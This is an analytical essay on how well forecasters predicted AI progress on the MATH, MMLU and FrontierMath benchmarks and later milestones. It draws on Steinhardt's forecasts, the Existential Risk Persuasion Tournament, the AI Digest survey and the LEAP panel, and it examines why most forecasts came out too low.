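The MMLU record rose much more smoothly over time than the MATH record. Its largest rise after the contest opened was about 11 points, compared with 43.4 for MATH. But "smooth" somewhat overstates it, because there were only a handful of results and almost fifteen months passed between GPT-3's score and Gopher's. That gap was nearly as long as MATH went without a new record, though it ended in a modest rise.

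The order is reversed when scores are compared by model size. MATH scores rose steadily as PaLM and Minerva models got larger. On MMLU, Wei and colleagues found a jump in GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, where only the largest versions did much better than guessing.

As with GPT-3, some of that abruptness may come from missing sizes, because DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. PaLM had a middle size, which scored close to halfway between the other two on MMLU's science and mathematics questions (22.0%, 39.1% and 58.7%). The type of training also mattered. Hendrycks and colleagues found that even a 60-million-parameter version of UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned model, scored 29.3% on MMLU, a little above chance.

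MMLU scores improved fairly smoothly over time. MATH scores improved fairly smoothly with model size when the method stayed the same, but their improvement over time was not smooth. A forecaster looking only at a chart of past MATH scores would have had no warning of Minerva.

### What could an informed observer have put together in August 2021?

Much of Minerva's method was available when the contest opened. Hendrycks and colleagues had shown how valuable mathematical training could be when a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on their collection of exercises, scored 5.4% on MATH. That was about the same as the score of a GPT-3 model 130 times its size without that training. Large amounts of mathematical writing were also easy to find, and the research papers in Minerva's training text went up only to February 2021, before the contest opened.

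Written-out reasoning was even older. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) made the technique widely known, but it traces the use of written steps for mathematical word problems back to 2017. In February 2021, six months before the contest, Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* described ways to make GPT-3 break a problem into parts before answering. It also cited users who had already got impressive results on mathematics problems by leading GPT-3 through the steps in a dialogue.

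In the original MATH tests, the largest GPT-3 did not show its working. To save space, the researchers gave it sample problems with final answers but no solutions, and they limited its output to 20 tokens. It therefore scored 5.2% when answering almost immediately. A careful reader could have noticed that the most promising combination, a very large model that showed its working, was still untested.

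Voting was less obvious. Lewkowycz's team took the method from a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, so an observer in August 2021 would have had to think of it independently. But researchers already combined the answers of several models to improve accuracy, and in July 2021 OpenAI had shown that its code-writing model Codex solved more problems when it could make many attempts.

The smallest Minerva gives a rough idea of what these pieces could have achieved. Models with about 8 billion parameters had existed since 2019. A laboratory that trained one on mathematical text in 2021 and had it write out its solutions might have scored near 14%, or near 25% with voting. A score in the forties seems possible with a model the size of GPT-3. These figures may be somewhat high, since PaLM could have been a better starting point than the models of 2021. Outsiders couldn't easily test this, because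 OpenAI did not let customers give GPT-3 that much additional training. Minerva's 50.3% depended on the largest version of PaLM, which Google did not announce until April 2022.

Some evidence at the time also pointed the other way. Written-out solutions had given a disappointing result, and when Hendrycks and colleagues added questions and answers from a mathematics website to their training exercises, the score fell from 6.2% to 6.0%. This made ordinary mathematical web text look useless, although such text later made up half of Minerva's mathematical training data.

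They also calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. This estimate follows from their GPT-2 scores, which rose from 5.4% to 6.9% as the number of parameters grew fifteenfold, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the other 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases. Minerva passed 40% with 62 billion parameters, or about 6 × 10¹⁰.

The calculation was, however, a fairly good estimate of what size alone could do. The same trend line gives about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues had correctly said that large gains would require new methods. But the trend line could not be used to predict how soon somebody would combine the methods already in print, so an observer who accepted it still had to judge that separately.

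## Did forecasters do better after the surprise?

Forecasters did better when they looked about a year ahead. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell well inside his ranges. At the start of 2025, the forecast from a survey of 421 people who follow AI closely was within a point of that year's score on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. Longer-range forecasts were usually too low, and in 2026 AI's progress in mathematics again exceeded what almost all forecasters had predicted.

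### Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023

Seventeen days after Google announced Minerva, Steinhardt published forecasts that he and his research group had made in about an hour. They listed considerations, looked up data, wrote down first guesses, then discussed and revised them. For MATH, they used several approaches.

One was to list the ways someone could improve on Minerva. The most promising was a better method of choosing among the model's attempts. When the 62-billion-parameter Minerva made 256 attempts per problem, it produced at least one sound solution on at least 68% of problems, but majority voting picked the right answer on only 43.4%. A perfect selection method could therefore add about 25 points, and Steinhardt found a gain of 8 points easy to imagine. He guessed that more mathematical training would add about 5 points, a better-trained version of PaLM would add about 4, and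 better written-out reasoning would add 3 to 5. He didn't expect all of this to happen within a year. If a large organisation made a serious attempt, his median forecast was a gain of 21 points, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28.

Steinhardt also extended the past trend. He calculated that the record had risen 2.9 points a month since MATH came out (though 43.4 points over sixteen months is 2.7 a month), which would take it to 85% by June 2023. Because large early gains on other benchmarks had usually been followed by slower ones, he assumed that progress would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.

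Steinhardt also estimated the chance that a year would pass without a relevant new paper. He counted six papers since the start of 2019 that introduced language models and set records across many tests, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a steady average rate λ, the chance of a year without one is e^(−λ), here 18%. For papers aimed at mathematics he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. If the two kinds of work were independent, the chance of neither would be 0.18 × 0.33, or 6%. He raised this to 12% because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other, and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

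Putting all this together gave him a median of 71%. The crowd on Metaculus was at 74%, so he raised his median to 73%. In his final forecast, he gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%.

For MMLU he started from 74.2% instead of the official record of 67.5%, because a system combining Chinchilla and Minerva could already have scored about that much. Known improvements would add 5 points and bring the score to 79%. A second estimate, using three-quarters of the past pace of 1.2 points a month, would add 10.8 points and bring it to 85%. He allowed for an 18% chance that no record-setting language model would appear, and ended with a median of 82%.

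The MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU record reached 86.4%, at the 66th.

Steinhardt's reasoning was also fairly accurate. He had expected most of the progress on MMLU to come from general improvements in language models, and GPT-4 set the record with no special training for the test. OpenAI researchers set the MATH record by fine-tuning GPT-4. The better selection method at the top of his list did arrive, but the rules disqualified it. Steinhardt credited about eight points to a step in which the researchers had the model write solutions, kept those with correct answers, and trained it on them. They had meant this step only to tidy the format.

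He also found that he had forgotten newer models would train on more text as well as being larger, and had not considered that a record-setting model might be worse than its predecessor in some way. The new model had 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. These oversights pushed his forecast in opposite directions, so it was accurate partly by luck.

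### How hard was the 2023 question?

By July 2022, the score being forecast for MATH had to lie between 50.3% and 100%. A forecaster who knew only this and spread her probability evenly over that range would have had a median of 75%, and the actual score would have fallen at her 39th percentile. On MMLU, the same method gives a median of 84% and puts the actual score at the 58th percentile.

Steinhardt's distributions were only slightly better than the even spread. Near the actual MATH score, he put about 2.4% of his probability on each percentage point, compared with 2.0% for the even spread. On MMLU, the figures were about 3.6% and 3.1%. His forecast also allowed for a year in which nobody published anything, when the even spread would have done badly. Still, his big advantage over the 2021 crowd was a wide distribution, which a forecaster could have chosen without knowing much about language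 models.

The 2021 contest closed nine months before its first deadline, while Steinhardt was forecasting more than eleven months ahead, so a shorter horizon doesn't explain the improvement.

Hypermind's forecasts are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because the platform covered the same benchmarks in both years. The table shows each forecast of how many points the record would rise by the next deadline. Hypermind's 2022 figures are median forecasts from July, a month before that round closed.

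| Forecast | Benchmark | Expected rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH | 5.8 | 43.4 |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| Hypermind, 2022 | MATH | 13.8 | 19.3 |
| Hypermind, 2022 | MMLU | 5.0 | 18.9 |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MATH | 22.7 | 19.3 |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MMLU | 14.5 | 18.9 |

Hypermind's forecasters improved greatly on MATH. Their final range included the outcome and was narrower than Steinhardt's, and he judged that their forecast was better than his. They got worse on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out publicly while the round was still open that a combination of two existing models could have scored higher. The eventual result was again far outside their distribution as it stood when the round closed in August.

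The Metaculus crowd did about as well as Steinhardt. Its forecasts were slightly higher than his on both benchmarks, and he thought it had done slightly better overall, since he had undershot on MMLU by more than he overshot on MATH. The two sets of forecasts were not fully independent, because he had adjusted his MATH forecast towards the crowd's.

The Metaculus crowd was less accurate further ahead. Its median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 88%, and models reached about 98%. The crowd therefore expected the best system to fail on 12% of the problems, roughly six times the actual rate of about 2%.

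### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested a different group over a longer period. Participants forecast dangers to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with nearer events that might show whose forecasts to trust. In total, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts came from all the tournament's subjects, so only some specialised in AI.

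The tournament had four stages, and its organisers rewarded people for persuading others as well as for being accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views on the largest questions.

On MATH, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably by October. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 record would exceed 55%, a threshold barely above Minerva's recent score. Steinhardt attributed the low estimate to their missing the Minerva result, which came out shortly before the first forecasts were due. One participant took the Hypermind crowd's error on MATH as a warning against underestimating progress again.

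The earlier surprise wasn't enough to make the tournament's forecasts accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared those answers with the final forecasts. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY is a multiple-choice reading test on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
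| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The last row concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, which sets six problems a year. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level, solving every problem except the sixth, which was the hardest. Both groups had thought this was very unlikely to happen so soon.

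The experts had given the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. An outcome with a one-in-four chance isn't very surprising, so the experts' benchmark forecasts were tolerable and their only clear miss was the olympiad. The superforecasters were far off on three of the four. The four results aren't fully independent tests, because better language models help with all of them.

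The AI experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but this may be partly because experts were optimistic about their own subject. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and on climate technology the experts did worse. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate only on AI.

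### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked its readers to forecast AI performance on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

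The FrontierMath benchmark contains original problems that typically take a research mathematician hours or days. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld uses everyday computer chores. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | After OpenAI announced o3 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
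|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. The median respondent expected more than half of the eventual gain on every benchmark and overestimated the gain on SWE-bench Verified. In 2021, the Hypermind crowd had expected less than a seventh of the first year's gain on MATH.

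The FrontierMath forecast's apparent accuracy needs careful interpretation because, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, twelve times the earlier record. Anyone who answered after that had already seen the year's most surprising result. AI Digest added the new scores only several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents worked from the old figures and some from the new. A median forecast of 40% is fairly ordinary when the record is 24%, but bold when it is 2%.

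Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, answered about a week before the o3 announcement. When she reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, which she underestimated just before scores on it jumped. She still finished third of the 421, so even people who knew the field well could overestimate a year's progress.

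Forecasters did worst on Cybench. Of the few respondents who explained their forecasts, some expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Others said the tasks were hard and didn't look at the trend. The final score came from a model that solved 32 of 39 tasks, so the forecast was only about eight tasks too low.

Epoch AI judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it believed the final score was 66.3%. It later corrected the score to 72.6%, which doubles the error. The conclusion that the crowd was mostly right about benchmarks still seems fair, but it is based on median forecasts, which don't show whether individual forecasters' ranges were wide enough.

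The same respondents, who expected AI to transform the world within a few years, were less accurate about revenue. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a baseline that was several months old, but Epoch AI estimates that a current one would have raised their forecast only to about $19 billion.

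### FrontierMath in 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose 339 members include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more.

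AI systems passed 90% about four years ahead of that date. The record was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the record still passed his forecast for the end of 2026 a year early.

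Cotra made her forecast later, and her error was small compared with Todd's. In January 2026 she expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, roughly double the score at the time. She based this on the recent trend in an index that combines 37 benchmarks, then subtracted a few points because progress tends to slow as scores approach the maximum. Her forecast was at least 14 points too low.

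Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, changed the benchmark during this period. Its new version, released on 12 June 2026, fixed or removed 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and 5 removals among the main set's 300 problems, and more in an extra-hard set called Tier 4. A model that solved a faulty problem correctly might have received no credit, so some of the rise from 40% to 94% could come from more accurate marking.

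Suppose, as a worst case, that all 128 of those problems had been impossible to get right. Only 172 sound problems would have remained, and a score of 40.7% on the full set would mean that the best model had solved about 71% of them. Todd's 32% would correspond to about 56%. Both are still far below 94%, and many of the faults were probably less serious than this. The corrections may explain part of the jump, but the forecasts were too low even after allowing for them.

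OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of its problems, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences between companies' scores. But results from the July 2026 olympiad support the same conclusion. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems earned perfect scores of 42. The contest's problems were new, so the systems couldn't have trained on them. In January, Cotra had given about an 80% chance that AI would be able to solve the hardest one.

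### The Millennium Prize problems

LEAP also asked about mathematical problems that, unlike benchmark questions, had no known answers. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven important unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the summer of 2025, when LEAP asked its panel how soon AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it.

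In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast among 277 experts was a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to what one would get by assuming that AI would solve these problems about as often as humans had. Humans solved one in 25 years, a rate of 0.04 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The rate is very rough because it is based on a single event, and most panellists surely didn't do this calculation.

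An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this forecast alone is only weak evidence against the panel's judgment. The forecast also depended on the Clay institute's process. The question resolves as "yes" only if the institute reports a solution, and the institute requires at least two years between a solution's publication and a prize. Many panellists with low forecasts mentioned this delay, which would make 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI achieved. Todd noted in October 2026 that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years. The 20% forecast for 2030 is therefore a better guide to what the panel thought AI could do.

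Other forecasts were more clearly off. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. That question had only 17 forecasters, and its criteria are harder to meet, because the AI must work independently and a journal must publish the proof after peer review.

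A quarter of the LEAP experts, however, had given it at least an even chance of happening by 2030. Many of the more confident panellists cited a January 2025 statement by DeepMind's chief executive that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within eighteen months. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes. Sceptics tended to ignore this statement or dismiss it as corporate talk. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

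The company's statement was about right on timing, although a different company, OpenAI, published the solution. The people who made the claim had information that outsiders lacked, as did the contestant who knew GPT-4's score in 2022, so there was less reason than usual to discount a company's claim about its own work.

The sceptics' main argument was that olympiad and Millennium problems require different kinds of thinking. Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, they said, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career and needs new concepts. Several thought that language models would need an entirely new design to solve a Millennium problem. Todd had held a milder version of this view. He expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new insights, but in mathematics that gap closed within about a year.

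### Scoring forecasts before the deadline

Todd reviewed about eighteen months of forecasts, extending well beyond mathematics, and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic; developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. METR, an independent evaluator, measures models' "80% time horizon", which is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete four times out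 of five. Most forecasters expected it to be about three hours by the end of the year, and models reached that in April.

Later forecasts weren't much better on that measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, again for the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. By the time the forecasts were published, models had already made most or all of the predicted gain.

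However, any review in October will find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters erred equally in both directions, because a record can only rise. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in April, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. For example, Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue was $225 billion by the end of 2026. He suspected it might be too high, but in October it was still unresolved.

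This bias can't account for misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it matters for the general claim that almost everyone underestimated progress. Events had so far moved at only 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Cotra's predictions for 2026 are a fairer test, because she included both tasks she expected AI to manage and tasks she expected it to fail. In January she picked five areas: playing games, designing games, making videos, organising events and mathematics. In each area she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance.

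By mid-August, with four and a half months to go, she judged that AI had managed three of the five easier tasks. It could play a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, probably produce a simple story game, and solve the hardest olympiad problem. It was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. Of the harder tasks, nobody had seen an AI organise a wedding, and the only one it had arguably managed was writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, which she had doubted it could do. It had since proved theorems of that quality, but several people told her that it still couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper.

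If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should solve about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. The August tally was on track or slightly ahead. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

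### Who was forecasting, and what?

The good one-year forecasts and the poor longer-range ones came mostly from different people, so the time span may not fully explain the difference in accuracy. The clearest comparison is on FrontierMath. At the start of 2025, the median AI Digest respondent expected a score of 40% by the end of that year. In August 2025, Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026, and most of his fellow panellists expected less, even though the panel had more evidence and was forecasting for a date a year later.

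The Forecasting Research Institute sought out experts whom governments might consult, while AI Digest's respondents followed an AI newsletter and chose to fill in a survey. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to do that, and they will look like good forecasters in years when progress is rapid. But within the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored no better than those who expected them later. Following the field closely may have mattered more than expecting rapid progress.

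Steinhardt, Cotra and Todd are also a small and unusual sample. All three published their forecasts and then scored them in public, which careless forecasters seldom do. Steinhardt noted in 2023 that he had only two results to judge himself by.

The choice of questions favours large rises. Organisers want benchmarks that AI hasn't yet mastered but might, because a test stuck near zero or close to its maximum makes a dull question. Scores on the benchmarks they choose have plenty of room to climb, so a forecaster who expects little change will be wrong more often than on measures chosen at random. By contrast, across all the resolved XPT questions, which included many rare events and slow trends, participants would on average have done better by predicting no change.

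## Why were the forecasts too low?

The forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low for different reasons. On MATH, forecasters probably expected a hard benchmark to stay hard, and gave too little weight to how quickly scores on other new benchmarks had risen. On MMLU, they expected gains in the record score to slow sooner than they did. Forecasters also badly underestimated how much companies would spend on training AI, though that error probably mattered little before 2023. Few contestants explained their forecasts in 2021, so much of the evidence comes from other contests where people made similar errors and wrote down their reasons.

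### Which forecasts were too low?

Forecasters didn't underestimate everything about AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned a forecasting tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked the forecasts on those questions for bias. The questions covered benchmark records, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

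For each question, Prieto calculated the outcome's percentile in the crowd's final forecast distribution. Outcomes should spread evenly across the percentiles if forecasts are well calibrated, and bunch at the high percentiles if forecasters expect too little progress. Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no significant departure from an even spread.

The forecasts were balanced overall because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. It also overestimated the economic measures, but by so little that chance could explain the error.

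Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI. One set of computing questions used the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers in a field over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast the field is growing. These problems weaken the contrast between benchmarks and other measures, but they don't affect the finding that forecasts for benchmarks were too low.

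The crowd's ranges were also too narrow when it was too optimistic. When it overestimated progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, outcomes between the 10th and 50th percentiles would be four times as common as outcomes below the 10th. Metaculus reviewed 152 of its own resolved AI questions and found that the crowd did much better than a forecast that treated all outcomes as equally likely. On numerical questions, the crowd's average penalty was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for that forecast. But one of the analysts said the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst.

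Forecasters don't underestimate all technology. XPT participants expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. An explanation of the low forecasts on MATH and MMLU therefore can't assume that forecasters are always too cautious.

### Expecting little change

Experienced forecasters often start by assuming that next year will look much like this one, which works well on most subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants with two mechanical rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Individual participants beat neither rule. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Both rules benefited from the questions chosen, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities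 that change slowly.

XPT participants applied similar caution to fast-moving parts of AI. They forecast how much less computation developers would need to train an image classifier to a fixed standard. This efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, or about 72% a year. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes a team that thought such a rate was very hard to sustain and would probably fall back towards the average. The superforecasters' range for 2024 to 2030 implied improvement of 23% to 58% a year, entirely below the past rate.

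If this caution comes from forecasting other subjects, it should be strongest among generalists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites Steinhardt's results as showing that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark progress.

But the same superforecasters expected far too much change in climate technology. The Hypermind crowd of 2021 also expected progress on MATH, predicting that the record would nearly double in a year and then rise faster. A no-change forecast of 6.9% would have been even further from the actual 50.3% than the crowd's forecast was. The trend rule had almost no data to extrapolate from, because nobody had yet beaten the score published with the benchmark.

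The habit of expecting progress to slow explains the low forecasts better on MMLU than on MATH, especially in the second year. In July 2022, extending the past trend would have given an MMLU score of about 82% for June 2023, much closer to the actual 86.4% than Hypermind's forecast of 72.5%. But on MATH, the same method would have overshot by about 15 points, so forecasters were right to expect a slowdown there.

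### Judging a benchmark by how hard it looks

MATH looked hard for both people and models. Most college-educated adults would solve well under half of its problems, and Planned Obsolescence quotes the benchmark's creators as saying that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size". If that continued, they wrote, substantial progress would require better algorithms and not just larger models.

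This remark was right that progress would require better methods, but Planned Obsolescence takes it to imply that progress would be slow. That follows only if one also assumes that better methods were years away, and most of the methods Minerva used had already been published.

Some forecasters also reasoned from difficulty on Cybench, the hacking benchmark in AI Digest's survey. They stressed how hard the tasks were, but Epoch AI couldn't see how they had turned that impression into a number. The other common argument was that companies would not publish high scores. This was at least relevant, since the forecast was for the highest published score, but it also proved wrong.

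Low forecasts for OSWorld, the survey's test of everyday computer chores, had a similar cause. Some respondents pictured how a person would do the tasks and thought a model would have to interpret images as well as text, which tended to be difficult for language models. But a model could do many of the tasks through text commands, without using the graphical interface.

Judging by difficulty can also make a forecast too high. In May 2025 Epoch AI's reviewer expected the FrontierMath record to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could handle graduate mathematics should have solved most of them. The record reached only 40.7%. The reviewer concluded that these levels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve.

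Surveys of AI researchers show errors in both directions too. According to Planned Obsolescence, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 when AI would reach various milestones. AI then progressed more slowly than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language. She repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers thought AI was still years from writing a high-school history essay, but it could write one within months.

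Apparent difficulty is a good explanation for why people who knew MATH well, such as Steinhardt, expected low scores on it. It is less convincing for the Hypermind forecasters, who were more optimistic than he was. It explains even less about the MMLU forecasts, because the largest GPT-3 had already done far better on MMLU than the smaller versions, which gave forecasters a reason to expect gains from larger models.

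### Underestimating investment

In the XPT, superforecasters and experts expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. For 2024, Hadshar gives median forecasts of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. These forecasts imply cost growth of roughly 20% a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs actually grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, so they rose about as much every two months as the forecasters expected in a year.

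Training costs passed the 2030 forecast about five years early. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million to train Grok 4, released in 2025, which is roughly three to five times what the XPT groups expected for 2030. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. The most expensive known run in that data cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. The data cover only some models, so the true maximum could be higher.

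A single training run is also a small part of what companies spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing power for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth went to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, the production of artificial training data, and other research.

Participants had some good reasons for their caution. Several teams thought the cost of the largest training runs had stayed at around $10 million for years. One pointed out that if an earlier spending trend had continued, a run would have cost at least $200 million by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Technology companies were also cutting costs in 2022. Another team used the Chinchilla result to argue that developers would run short of text, and therefore build smaller models and use less computing power.

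Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that many participants then multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Those with higher forecasts instead estimated how much companies could afford, based on their budgets and the cost of past projects such as the Manhattan Project. This gave much larger figures because the leading companies had tens of billions of dollars in cash.

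Discussion made the experts' forecasts worse. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post, using charts from the tournament's report, noted that the experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and then moved down by more than the superforecasters' moved up. Another commenter had noticed that superforecasters often defer to one another, and suspected groupthink. The experts probably discounted what they knew about AI because they deferred to people with good forecasting records, which is sensible in general.

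Some forecasts were too high. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025. She became less confident of this in 2022, but Planned Obsolescence still described it as likely in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost is about half that. Epoch AI had projected from the trend that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

Spending explains little of the 2022 misses, because a contestant could have predicted it perfectly up to June 2022 and still missed on both benchmarks. One XPT team estimated that PaLM, the model behind Minerva, cost about as much as AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017. Even the smallest Minerva model scored higher on MATH than the crowd had forecast. On MMLU, Chinchilla used about as much computing power as Gopher, which DeepMind had trained before the contest opened.

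The error matters more for the later deadlines. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run in 2023 cost $60 million, about six times what XPT teams had regarded as normal. GPT-4 set the MMLU record that year, and OpenAI based the model that set the MATH record on GPT-4. Higher spending probably contributed to both results, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about GPT-4 to show how much.

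### Ignoring what happened on other benchmarks

A forecaster who knew nothing about language models could still have asked how scores on new benchmarks usually change. After the 2022 results, one reader of Steinhardt's review suggested the example of LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The record rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced LAMBADA to 49% within a year, almost the same rise as on MATH.

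In reply, another commenter pointed to a chart in a 2021 paper on Dynabench, a platform for creating benchmarks that are harder for AI to master. The chart, which was available before Steinhardt's contest opened, shows AI systems catching up with human scores on well-known tests, and doing so much faster on the newer ones.

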